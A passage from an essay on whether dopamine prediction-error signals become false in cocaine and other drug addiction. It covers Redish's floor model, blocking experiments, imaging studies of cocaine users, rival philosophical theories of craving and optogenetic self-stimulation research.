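| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
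| 8 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.20 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 0.20 | −0.65 |

For the first three doses, cocaine has the same effect as the ordinary reward of 1.2. From the fourth dose on, V is above 1 and the floor applies, so each dose adds 0.1 to the value of cocaine, while the other two values level off.

For those first three doses, the error from cocaine has the right sign but is 0.2 too large. From the fourth dose on, the sign is also wrong. At the tenth, the learner predicts 1.65 and gets 1, so the error should be −0.65, but the dopamine signal is +0.2. If the signal means that feedback exceeded the prediction, it is false here whether "feedback" refers to the reward input, the outside event or the benefit. It is also a bad instruction, because it moves V further from the correct value.

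The floor causes this, not the addition. Without the floor, V would rise only to 1.2. The midbrain would then compute an error of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 at each dose, the neurons would fire a little less, and this dip would offset the 0.2 that the drug adds. Redish in effect assumes that dips cannot offset the drug's addition. This assumption has some physiological support, because dopamine neurons already fire slowly at rest and have little room to slow down. Redish also notes that firing falls much less when an expected reward fails to arrive than it rises when an unexpected one does arrive.

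### What the model predicts

In the model, a drug user's choices should depend on how often they have taken the drug. With the numbers in the table, a rat that has had five doses values cocaine at 1.25 and should favour juice worth 1.5. After ten doses it values cocaine at 1.75 and should favour cocaine instead. Redish's simulations used r = 1 and a much smaller surge, D = 0.025, so the change took hundreds of choices. Agents that had made 750 to 1,000 choices needed a larger alternative reward to draw them away from the drug than agents that had made 250 to 500. Redish suggests that this may be why vouchers for staying off cocaine help some patients but not all, and predicts that vouchers will work best early in an addiction.

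In the model, price should also matter less with each dose. A cost of 0.5 removes half the value of the juice, but less than a third of the value that cocaine has after ten doses. In the simulations, rising costs reduced drug choices about half as steeply as choices of natural rewards. The model differs here from the economists' theory of rational addiction, in which users correctly maximise value over time but give too little weight to the distant rewards of quitting. Redish takes that theory to imply that drug users respond to price much as buyers of other goods do, however long they have used the drug.

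A third prediction is that, after training, cocaine will raise dopamine twice, once at the cue and again when the drug arrives. A natural reward causes a burst only at the cue that announces it. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues on rats that had learnt to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, increased sharply at both moments. This is good evidence that the brain does not fully cancel the drug's dopamine, but it doesn't show whether the rat still learns anything from the remaining dopamine.

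Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug really grows for ever, so he also ran simulations in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. After n doses, every reward and every surge counted for only 0.99ⁿ of its original size. The results were similar, but all values stayed finite. In the example above, the increments of 0.1 would shrink by 1% a dose and add up to less than 10, however many doses followed. The signal would still be false each time, but by a shrinking amount. So the claim that cocaine keeps producing a false surprise depends on the floor but not on unlimited growth.

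### Blocking

The clearest way to test for a floor uses blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered. A rat first learns that a light precedes food. The experimenter then presents a tone together with the light, followed by the same food, and finally presents the tone alone. Typically the rat shows little sign of having learnt anything about the tone, although rats without the earlier training on the light do learn about it. Kamin concluded that learning requires surprise, and a rat that already expects food after the light is not surprised when the food arrives.

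The standard formula gives this result if the learner adds up the predictions from all the cues present, which *The Dopamine Prediction Error* calls a "summed-error term":

δ = r − (V_light + V_tone)

If training with juice has raised V_light to 1, the first pairing with the tone gives δ = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the tone's value stays at 0. After ten doses of cocaine, V_light is 1.75, but δ is still 0.2 and the tone gains 0.1 at every pairing. Redish concluded that cocaine "should not show blocking".

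The arithmetic supports a weaker prediction than that. A rat that hears the tone without earlier training has a first error of 1.2, so the tone gains 0.6 at once, six times as much as in the pretrained rat. The difference is larger with Redish's own D of 0.025. Ten pairings would raise the tone's value to about 0.13 in a pretrained rat and to about 1.06 in a rat that learnt about the tone alone. An experimenter who found the first group responding an eighth as strongly as the second would report blocking, even if the model were correct. A short experiment can therefore rule out a large surge, but it might miss a small one that could still matter over hundreds of doses.

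Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested the prediction in rats that gave themselves cocaine. They found that blocking did occur, with an established cocaine cue keeping a new cue from gaining its full influence over drug-seeking. Jaffe and colleagues accept this result but suggest that cocaine may be the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine prolongs the effect of dopamine but slows the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine makes these neurons fire more of the short bursts that resemble a prediction error. On this view, nicotine is more likely than cocaine to escape blocking.

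They tested the idea on 134 male rats, which received either food pellets or infusions of nicotine into a vein. For ten days, half of each group got the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone, while the other half got the first cue and the reward at separate times. For four more days, all the rats got the reward together with a second cue. The first cue was still present for the rats that had learnt to predict the reward from it, and could block the second. Each rat could then press two levers, one of which turned on a cue. A score of 0.5 means the rat pressed both levers equally, and a higher score means it pressed the cue lever more.

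| Group | Rats | Score for first cue | Score for second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, first cue predicted reward | 32 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Food, first cue did not | 26 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine, first cue predicted reward | 29 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Nicotine, first cue did not | 34 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With food, earlier training lowered the score for the second cue from 0.69 to 0.59, which is blocking. With nicotine, earlier training did not lower the score. But the nicotine rats without earlier training scored only 0.55, which was not reliably different from 0.5. They had apparently learnt very little about the second cue, so there was hardly any learning to block. The size of the blocking effect also did not differ significantly between food and nicotine (p = 0.08).

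Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. These rats scored 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not significant. The eight most responsive food rats dropped significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. With only seven animals, a real drop of 0.17 could easily fail to reach significance, so this is weak evidence that nicotine escapes blocking. Blocking is also not always easy to produce with ordinary rewards. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions that some researchers had difficulty replicating it in rats.

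If δ cannot fall below D, a rat can never learn that a dose of cocaine was worse than it expected. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) gave rats cocaine rewards that were smaller than expected. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rats pressed the lever less. This suggests that a drug can produce a negative error. A small D might explain the blocking result, but not this one, because in Redish's equation even a tiny D keeps the error positive after a disappointing dose.

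Lehmann and colleagues tested whether the value of a drug cue keeps growing with repeated doses. The dopamine burst at a cue should reflect the cue's value, so if the value kept growing, a drug cue should eventually cause a much larger burst than a cue for food or water. They trained rats with one tone that preceded sugar water, another that accompanied an infusion of the opioid remifentanil, and a third that had no consequence. In 21 dopamine neurons, the responses to the sugar and drug tones did not differ, although in a later test the rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar.

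In a second experiment, five rats got water after one cue, and water plus remifentanil after another. The drug cue caused a slightly larger response than the water cue. But the same was true in six rats that got saline instead of the drug, so the difference probably came from the sounds used as cues. The rats with a history of opioids differed in that their neurons responded more strongly to both cues and to the water. Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids amplify the response to reward in general, instead of building up the value of drug cues. They add that animals offered a free choice often prefer modest food rewards to drugs, which is hard to explain if the drug's value keeps growing.

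This is strong evidence against a large runaway effect, at least for opioids. Cocaine may differ, since it slows dopamine neurons, whereas opioids excite them. Remifentanil also raised firing gradually over tens of seconds, while the response to sugar ended within about a second. The experiments recorded the neurons' firing, not the dopamine that reached the striatum, where cocaine acts.

The slow time course may be another reason why dopamine could stay high after a predicted dose without causing much learning. The connections that store V may respond mainly to brief bursts, and a gradual rise may have a different effect, such as a general increase in readiness to act. If those connections don't use the lingering dopamine to correct predictions, then on a theory like Millikan's it doesn't mean "better than predicted", so it isn't false in that way. The case for calling cocaine's dopamine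 false therefore depends on the dopamine still driving learning, and the experiments on blocking and smaller doses make that doubtful.

### Errors about other rewards

Cocaine may also affect the error signals that money or juice produces in a user, long after any single dose. In *Reduced neural encoding of utility prediction errors in cocaine addiction*, Konova and colleagues (2023) scanned people with chronic cocaine addiction while they played a gambling game, and compared them with people who had never used cocaine. *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles*, an account from Rutgers University, reports that the participants with addiction had used cocaine for an average of 18 years and that the game offered small sums of money, either guaranteed or by chance.

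In both groups, activity in the ventral striatum tracked the difference between what people got and what they expected, once the researchers adjusted for each person's attitude to risk. This error signal was weaker in the cocaine users. When Konova and colleagues separated its two components, they found that expecting a reward reduced activity by the same amount in both groups, but receiving one increased it less in the users. In the formula, r was smaller and V was normal. For example, if everyone expects 0.5 and a win gives r = 1 in other people but r = 0.6 in a user, the user's error is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

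*Temporal difference error prediction signal dysregulation in cocaine dependence*, an earlier study of 14 cocaine-dependent people and 14 controls, used juice as the reward and also found weaker responses to unexpected rewards in several brain regions. PsyPost quotes Rita Goldstein, the senior researcher on the gambling study, describing other work in which error signals in cocaine users varied with how recently they had taken the drug. She thinks users may take cocaine partly because it restores a normal response to good outcomes.

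These results do not directly test Redish's model, because the gambling game did not use cocaine as a reward. They do fit his modified version rather well, in which each dose makes dopamine less effective for every reward, not only the drug. Long use should then shrink r for money too, roughly as Konova and colleagues found. The participants also knew the odds of each gamble, so their expectations need not have come from a changed dopamine system. But Konova and colleagues scanned people only after years of use. As Rutgers notes, the study cannot show that cocaine caused the difference, and people who already responded weakly to ordinary rewards may have been more likely to become addicted.

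Whether a weakened error is false depends on where it was weakened. If the brain receives less reward input from a win, δ is accurate about that input and only r could be wrong. Even r may be accurate if it represents what the money is worth to that person, since the money may matter less to someone who has used cocaine for 18 years. If the midbrain computed the difference correctly but the striatum then received too little dopamine, δ would be smaller than the actual difference. Brain scans of this kind measure blood flow, so they cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

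Experiments on rats suggest that cocaine can also affect the response to missing rewards. *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), summarizes a study in which dopamine neurons in rats with a history of taking cocaine did not reduce their firing when an expected reward failed to arrive. Their responses to unexpected rewards were smaller and badly timed. The opioid-exposed rats that Lehmann and colleagues studied still showed a dip in firing when sugar was missing, so the loss of the dip may be specific to cocaine, or to how the rats took it. Without the dip, a missing reward leaves V unchanged, and the rat goes on expecting a reward that no longer comes.

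Redish's original equation accidentally rules out negative errors even for food, because with D = 0 the larger of the two quantities can never be below 0. *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations* (Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues, 2023), which Redish co-wrote, points this out. It applies the floor only when the learner receives a drug and uses the ordinary formula for everything else.

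They also multiply each update by a salience factor, κ, so that V changes by αδκ. Apart from a term for delay, κ is 1 + log[(δ + δ̄)² + 1], where δ̄ is the average recent error. If a drug has kept that average at 0.5, then with natural logarithms a good surprise of 0.5 has a salience of about 1.7, and a disappointment of the same size has a salience of 1. The good surprise therefore changes V considerably more. This revision places part of the fault in how the learner weights errors, since unequal weights can make the learned value too high even when the errors themselves are accurate. However, the revised model keeps the floor for drugs, so it still can't explain how rats learn that a dose of cocaine was smaller than expected.

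### If learning does cancel the error

Suppose the experiments are right and the value of cocaine levels off. With the earlier numbers, it settles at 1.2, as it would for an ordinary reward of that size. The signal could still be false, because two arrangements give this result. In one, the drug raises the reward input to 1.2, the learner comes to predict 1.2, and the final error of 0 is correct. In the other, the input is only 1 and the drug adds 0.2 to the error. The learner still comes to predict 1.2, so the correct error after each dose is −0.2, but the drug's dopamine raises the signal to 0 and learning stops while the signal is still false. Blocking experiments cannot distinguish the two, since an added cue would gain no value in either. Cocaine's action on the transporters favours the second arrangement for at least part of the drug's effect.

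The first arrangement better supports the view that the error signal is true. The error is then correct about its input, and the remaining question is whether the reward signal r is false because cocaine does the user no good. Saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, is a useful test because nobody supposes that it defeats the learning mechanism. With saccharin, V rises to match r and the errors disappear. So if r is false for cocaine simply because the benefit is missing, it is false for saccharin too.

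Some people will find that absurd, because the saccharin solution tastes sweet to the rat and is sweet. Others will accept it, reasoning that animals evolved to like sweetness because sweet things contained sugar. For them, saccharin deceives the rat as a flicked pellet deceives a frog. They should then also say that bitter medicines deceive us, since bitterness presumably evolved as a warning of poison and many useful medicines are bitter. I don't think this is a serious problem for their view, because it seems natural enough to say that a medicine tastes poisonous when it isn't.

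Someone can call cocaine's reward signal false without taking this view of saccharin. Saccharin puts something sweet in the mouth, whereas injected cocaine reaches the brain without any such event. If r represents rewarding events, it is true for saccharin and false for cocaine. The two cases match only if r represents benefit.

Saccharin and cocaine also differ in how easily an animal could discover its mistake. Suppose that sugar produces a reward input of 1 from its taste and another 0.5 when it reaches the gut. A rat used to sugar will expect 1.5 from a sweet drink. If it gets saccharin, it receives only 1, an error of −0.5, and it can learn to value that drink less, provided the flavour differs a little. Buckner, who ties content to a learner's ability to correct its mistakes, could then say that the rat's predictions are about nourishment and that saccharin misleads it only for a time.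 No comparable error follows a dose of cocaine. The harm may come months later, after hundreds of doses, and a learner that discounts the future will hardly register it. A rat without the gut signal could not correct its mistake about saccharin any more easily than its mistake about cocaine.

It is also hard to say what cocaine's reward signal would be false about. Saccharin's signal is false about energy, a specific benefit that has long accompanied sweet taste. Cocaine does not imitate any particular taste or smell. It acts at a stage where food, water, warmth and other rewards have already been combined into a single quantity, so that quantity could only represent something as general as "good for the animal". But then even real sugar gives a false signal to someone who has eaten too much of it. We can avoid this result by saying that r represents energy, or whatever else the particular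 reward used to provide. Saccharin's signal is then clearly false, but there is no particular benefit that cocaine's signal falsely represents.

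## Craving: a correct calculation from a corrupted value

Suppose that someone who used cocaine for years has taken none for eight months. On the way home they turn a corner and see the man who used to sell it to them. There is no cocaine in their brain to prolong dopamine's effect, but dopamine rises anyway. According to the review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, cues that people associate with a drug can significantly increase dopamine release in the striatum. Say that years of use have given the sight of the dealer a stored value of 5, and that the street had a value of 0. No reward has arrived yet, so with γ = 1 the error is:

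δ = 0 + 5 − 0 = 5

The subtraction is correct, but the value of 5 assigned to the dealer is too high. The monkeys' neurons responded in the same way when a light signaled juice, and a midbrain that computed anything else here would be malfunctioning. Suppose that cocaine would now bring this person a reward of only 2. V predicts the reward that will actually follow, which depends on what the person does. If they were certain to buy some, the correct value for the dealer would be 2, and if there were a one in ten chance, it would be 0.2. The craving may make the prediction less inaccurate by making them more likely to buy, but even if they were certain to buy, the value would be too high by 3.

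The error is true if it means that the brain's prediction has just risen by 5, but false if it means that the person's prospects have improved by 5. The same applies to the red room example, where interference had raised the room's value. Similarly, a shop till with the wrong price for a loaf adds up correctly but overcharges the customer.

We call the till's total wrong because people use it to settle what they owe. Similarly, the brain seems to use the error as a sign that prospects have improved. With α = 0.1, an error of 5 raises the value of the street from 0 to 0.5, so next time the craving may begin before the person reaches the corner. The error is false because the stored value is false, and learning from it gives false values to places that never had anything to do with cocaine.

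Learning can undo this. If the person walks past and nothing follows, the next error is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, and the dealer's value drops to 4.5. Ten such encounters would bring it to about 1.7. But this learning requires the dip in firing that was missing in rats with a history of cocaine. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Anna Konova, who led the gambling study, as saying that people who track reward poorly find it "much harder to disengage from something that's no longer rewarding."

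### A change of mind at the corner

Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, argues that an error like this can change what the person thinks they should do. People often have to find money, a dealer and somewhere private before they can take an illegal drug. They plan this with some care, and they don't use in front of a police officer. An irresistible urge might explain why someone reaches for a drink, but it hardly explains this much planning. Levy infers that people judge using to be the best option while they are doing it. Yet the same people put time and energy into avoiding drugs, which suggests the opposite judgement. He proposes that they alternate between the two judgements.

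The mechanism comes from predictive processing. At home, the person's model of the world includes the judgement that they should stay off cocaine. The dealer then causes a large prediction error. A brain can remove an error by acting or by changing its model, and the person still has another model from the early days of use, when cocaine seemed a pleasure worth having. They adopt that model and see buying as the best thing to do. Once they have taken the drug, or spent long enough away from the cues, the costs stand out again and they return to the judgement that they should stay off cocaine.

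Levy compares this with delusions. In Capgras delusion, a man's wife looks the same but no longer feels familiar, and he comes to believe that an impostor has replaced her, which would explain the mismatch. If craving works this way, the falsehood that began in V ends up in a belief, and beliefs can clearly be false. The person learns nothing new about cocaine by turning the corner, except that some is for sale, so Levy counts the change of mind as a loss of control.

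The weak step is from the error to the judgement. An error of +5 means that more reward is expected than a moment ago, and someone can judge that they should abstain without expecting otherwise. Plenty of people abstain while fully expecting to be tempted, so giving up the judgement would not make the temptation any less surprising. Levy tries to answer this by arguing that dopamine responds to violated expectations of every kind. He relies partly on a brain-imaging experiment in which healthy volunteers played an allergist working out which foods made a patient ill. Surprising results changed activity in the prefrontal cortex, which he takes as a sign of dopamine activity. Findings about judging foods give only weak support to a claim about changing one's mind about cocaine, and Levy calls his proposal speculative.

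Levy's account explains why few of the American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam kept using it at home, where they seldom met the old cues, but so does any theory on which cues trigger craving. More distinctive evidence comes from research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. After a task that demanded self-control, people chose more tempting options, even when delivery was days away. An urge to have something now cannot easily explain a choice about next week, so Levy infers that their judgement had shifted. However, a joint replication by 23 laboratories in 2016 found almost no ego depletion, so this evidence gives his account little support.

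### Progress that has not happened

Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2020), in *Embodying addiction*, also start from predictive processing, but they argue that drugs give a misleading feeling rather than shift judgement. This requires a theory of valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, which Van de Cruys (2017) supplies in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*. Van de Cruys proposes that valence depends on how prediction errors are changing rather than on how few there are. It is positive while they shrink and negative while they grow, and unexpected changes in the rate produce the more intense emotions.

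Suppose a person's total error falls from 10 to 8 in an hour. If their brain expected it to fall by 1, they are doing better than expected and feel good. If it expected a fall of 4, the same hour is frustrating. *The Entangled Predictive Brain* (Miller, 2018), a thesis that contains an earlier version of the addiction paper, gives everyday examples. Scratching an itch brings little pleasure, because we expect the relief. Finding a rare book we have wanted for years is a delight, because we did not expect to make any progress towards finding it that day.

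Miller and colleagues take dopamine to set the brain's confidence, or "precision", that a course of action will lead to the states the brain expects to be in. They do not treat it as a reward prediction error. On their account, a drug that raises dopamine directly makes taking it seem an excellent way to deal with everything that matters to the person, including their debts and their marriage. The drug produces a feeling of progress, but the debts and the marriage stay as they were. The thesis calls this an "illusion of error reduction".

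The feeling that things are going better than expected may therefore also be false. If the drug only mimics the effect of reducing the brain's prediction errors, without reducing them, the feeling is wrong even about the brain. But *Predictive processing and candidate change processes in EMDR therapy*, a review centred on a treatment for trauma, suggests that drugs may reduce prediction error for a while. Someone who has stopped minding about their debts, for example, has one error fewer. The feeling is then accurate about the errors, and it misleads only because they shrank while the debts stayed the same. The review notes that direct tests of how precision changes in addiction remain limited, so it is hard to say which description is right.

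On this account, craving is a shortfall. When the person sees the dealer, their brain predicts the bodily state that used to follow, and they feel the gap between that state and their actual one as tension. Miller's example is a smoker stuck on a plane. *Hypernatural Monitoring*, a paper on smartphone addiction, also describes cravings as prediction errors. The reward-learning formula instead gives a surplus of +5 at the cue, and a shortfall only later, if no drug arrives. Craving is usually unpleasant, which fits a shortfall better. Van de Cruys similarly observes that carrying out habits brings no great pleasure, but people seem to feel bad if they don't carry them out in the usual setting. The tension would be accurate, because the gap is real. The mistake, as with the dealer's 5, is in what the brain has come to expect.

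Miller's account fits the later stages of addiction poorly. Miller holds that the drug keeps registering as better than expected however often the person takes it. This is in effect Redish's floor, and the experiments on blocking and disappointing doses are evidence against it. The account also seems to predict the wrong feeling. If pleasure is doing better than expected, the drug should always be pleasant, yet Miller accepts that the pleasure fades while the drug-seeking grows. The brain may get used to the faster rate, which would explain why the drug stops feeling good and everything else feels slow. But the drug would then no longer give an illusion of unexpected progress, and something else would have to explain why the person wants it so much.

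### Wanting without liking

In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2014), the philosopher Richard Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge explain craving without appealing to pleasure, felt or expected. Berridge is known for experiments that separate wanting from liking. In these experiments, a rat counts as wanting food if it tries to get it, and as liking food if the taste makes it stick out its tongue and suck its lips, as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98% of the dopamine neurons in the relevant regions would have starved if researchers had not fed them through a tube, but they still showed normal signs of pleasure when they tasted food. They could also learn to find a food disgusting after it had made them ill. This suggests that neither liking nor that kind of learning depends much on dopamine.

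Cindy Wyvell instead raised dopamine. She trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, on separate days, taught them that a sound announced free sugar. She then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the brains of some of them. These rats showed no more pleasure at the taste of sugar than the others, and in silence they pressed the lever no more often. When they heard the sound, with no sugar on offer, they pressed more than four times as often as they had before it, and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard it. The increase lasted only as long as the sound. If amphetamine had made the rats expect better sugar, they should have pressed more in silence too.

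Other rats had received amphetamine earlier, then none for ten days. When the sound played, they pressed twice as often as rats that had never had the drug. Of the rats in these experiments, they most resemble the person at the corner, because a cue had an exaggerated effect on them even though no drug was acting on them. Holton and Berridge think drugs make the brain lastingly more sensitive to cues. This sensitivity need not change what the brain expects to follow the cues.

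They can keep the arithmetic of prediction errors. Imagine a creature that samples a food several times and keeps a running average of how good it was:

new average = old average + (new sample − old average) ÷ number of samples

If three samples were worth 2 each and a fourth registers as 10, the average rises from 2 to 2 + 8 ÷ 4 = 4. The calculation is the same whether that 4 is a prediction of how good the food will be or sets how strongly the creature wants the food when it next sees some, with no prediction involved.

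On the second interpretation, the dealer's 5 is the strength of a desire, and craving cocaine is not a belief about it. Someone can crave it while believing, correctly, that it will be nasty and that they will lose their job over it. People can also crave things that don't deliver the drug. Holton and Berridge mention cocaine users who scrabble for white specks that are only sugar or grit, and smokers who would rather puff on a nicotine-free cigarette than receive nicotine through a vein.

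Such a desire may still have a mistake in its history. In Holton and Berridge's model, the brain credits each dopamine signal to whatever it registers as being consumed, so a drug that raises dopamine directly gets credit for goodness it did not supply. They describe the result as an irrational desire, not a false one. But in a healthy creature, the signal that forms the desire depends on how good the last sample was, so it seems the signal could be false when a drug triggers it. Craving would then be an irrational desire produced by a false signal, much as an officer might give a bad order because of a false report.

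Levy accepts that Berridge may be right about dopamine. He replies that dopamine might encode an error that arises elsewhere in the brain, and motivate the person to remove it, either by acting or by changing their mind. This makes the two theories compatible, but it means that the error that changes the person's mind in Levy's theory arises outside the dopamine system.

### How much of a craving is desire

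The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder would divide the dealer's 5 into two parts. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains their view that to desire something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward when you get it. The same system predicts rewards, and in addiction it predicts too much from the drug. The person in the example therefore has a desire of 2 for cocaine, and the other 3 comes from a false prediction. Arpaly and Schroeder think we should judge people by what they desire, so they conclude that this person deserves less blame than someone whose desire was 5.

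Arpaly and Schroeder separate the two parts because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober thinks they have identified desire with the wrong part. Desires make people pursue things, so they have to be active before the reward arrives, and only the prediction is active then. His example is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one decades later. Homer's mouth waters, but when he bites into the bar, it is far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that he never wanted that bar, only a taste he wrongly believed it would have. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and it disappointed him.

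If desires are the reward system's predictions, the whole 5 is desire, and that desire is too high by 3. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument for reduced blame then fails, because the mistaken 3 is as much the person's own desire as the rest. Pober accepts that a desire can have the same sort of content as a prediction. The two differ in how we should respond when the world doesn't match them. We should revise a belief about tomorrow's weather if it turns out wrong, but if we want sunshine and don't get it, we should change the weather if we can.

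As Levy reports their view, Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu think addicts have unusual preferences, not an incapacity. The 5 would measure how much this person prefers cocaine to an ordinary evening, and a preference isn't mistaken just because it is strong. Addicts do respond to reasons in ordinary ways. The psychologist Gene Heyman reports that most stop using drugs by about the age of 30, and that most do so without professional help. Holton and Berridge say that airline pilots and anaesthetists who will lose their jobs if they fail a drug test are remarkably good at giving up. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that drug cravings can be resisted and may sometimes differ little from ordinary ones.

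All this counts against compulsion, but not against a false prediction or an exaggerated want, since people can resist those too if they have a strong enough reason. Holton and Berridge object that people who have come through withdrawal should be the least likely to take the drug again, since they know the harm it does and have no withdrawal left to avoid. In fact they are much more likely to take it than people who never started. But those who started may have had a stronger taste for the drug, or fewer alternatives, in the first place, which weakens the comparison. It is harder for Foddy and Savulescu to explain why the person's preference should change when they turn the corner and see a dealer. They could say that the person prefers cocaine when it is on offer and sobriety when it isn't. But the other theories set out to explain this sudden reversal, and calling it a preference doesn't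 explain it.

### Whether craving yields to knowledge

Suppose a doctor convinces a person who craves cocaine that the drug has inflated the value their brain gives to their dealer. The craving should weaken if it is a judgement about cocaine, but if it is a want that makes no claim, the doctor's explanation does not contradict it. Holton and Berridge hold that believing a drug is harmful does not typically undermine the craving for it. But that belief is different from knowing why one craves the drug. A person can be sure that cocaine will ruin them and still expect, perhaps rightly, to enjoy it.

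A craving could survive the doctor's explanation even if cravings can be true or false. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and that appearance still misrepresents its shape. Levy holds that the judgement in favour of using the drug is partly built into perception, so on his account the drug could still look good after the explanation. A craving that vanished after the explanation would be more informative, because Berridge's theory gives no obvious reason why it should.

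Researchers could also ask people during a craving how much they expect to enjoy the drug. If Levy is right, the expected enjoyment should rise when the cue appears and fall after it has gone. If Berridge is right, people may want the drug more without expecting to enjoy it more. Researchers could also ask them to make a choice about next week's cocaine, since a changed judgement should affect that choice, whereas a want that depends on the cue might not. Another test would be to warn people in advance that they will meet a dealer. If craving is the error δ, someone who has expected the meeting since morning should feel little craving at the corner, because the error occurred at the time of the warning. If craving depends on the stored value, or on a want tied to the sight of the dealer, the warning should make less difference.

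Some treatments try to weaken craving without correcting any belief. Becattini, Lifshitz and Miller (2026), in *Learning to attenuate myself*, suggest that a meditation in which people move their attention slowly through the body could help with addiction, partly by making sensations linked to craving less prominent. If it works, that fits Berridge's view well, but it doesn't refute Levy's, because an appearance can have less influence on someone who stops attending to it.

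An experiment with salt complicates the contrast between wants and beliefs. Rats that had tasted a solution as salty as the Dead Sea, and hated it, wanted it as soon as their bodies were short of salt, without tasting it again. A value stored from past experience would have been negative, so their wanting did not simply follow that value. Holton and Berridge explain this differently. Holton is tempted to say that the first taste gave the rats a desire that lay dormant until they needed salt. Berridge thinks the rats only learnt that the liquid was salty, and the desire came later. If Berridge is right, a learnt fact can help produce a want as soon as a rat's body changes, so it is no longer obvious that learning a fact could never remove one.

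## Rats that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

Craving starts from a value that years of drug use have distorted, but dopamine neurons can be stimulated directly in an animal with no such history. An experimenter can control when the stimulation happens, how strong it is and what else is happening to the animal, and then see how the brain responds to a burst of dopamine that no reward caused.

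The method came from a chance observation. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second pulses of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. The septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, was among the best sites. One rat with an electrode there pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, averaging 742 presses an hour while the lever worked, and almost stopped when the current was off. In another early experiment, with electrodes at 76 points in the midbrain and forebrain, rats worked to get the current at 36 points and to avoid it at 11.

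These experiments showed that the current reinforced pressing, but not why. A current excites every kind of cell near the electrode tip, and fibres passing through the area. Nobody in 1954 knew that the brain used dopamine as a transmitter. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes how researchers later disrupted self-stimulation by blocking dopamine with drugs or lesions. Dopamine therefore matters, but the electrode may excite dopamine neurons only indirectly. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path* (2020) argues that the effect does not always have to pass through them.

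Optogenetics removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers breed rats in which only cells that make dopamine can switch on an added gene. They inject a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light strikes it, and implant an optical fibre above the dopamine neurons. A laser can then trigger a burst at a chosen moment, as *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains. Rats without the protein receive the same light to check whether the light itself has an effect.

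### A reward and an error in the same sum

Suppose that each press of a lever makes the laser add a burst of size D to whatever the dopamine neurons were already signalling. If no further reward follows, the error is:

δ = r + D − V

D enters the sum where r does. With r = 0 and D = 1, V climbs towards 1 and the error shrinks to zero, as it would with a drop of juice. For a learner that stores only V, an added error is a reward. It differs from one only if the laser overrides the neurons' own firing and fixes the size of the burst, because V then never settles. A rat would keep pressing in either case, so we can't tell from pressing alone how its brain treats the burst.

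But rats store more than V. They also learn that one sound goes with grain pellets and another with sugar pellets, and experimenters can test what a rat has learnt from a dopamine burst. The burst might add value to whatever came before it, as the standard theory holds. It might strengthen the rat's knowledge of which event follows which, without making anything more valuable. Or the burst might itself be an outcome that the rat learns to expect and seek, as it does food.

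| Test | Burst adds value | Burst links events | Burst is a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a burst make the rat learn about a redundant cue? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will the rat press a lever just to turn on a cue that came before bursts? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does such a cue make the rat press the lever that used to give bursts? | Yes, but other levers too | No | Yes, and only that lever |

### Learning about a redundant light

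Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used blocking, in which an established cue keeps a rat from learning about a new one. Over 14 or 15 sessions, rats first learnt that they could get sugar water from a port while a sound was playing. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, but the sugar water stayed the same. One group received a one-second train of 20 laser pulses with each delivery of sugar water. A second group received the same pulses between trials, and a third received the laser but lacked the light-sensitive protein.

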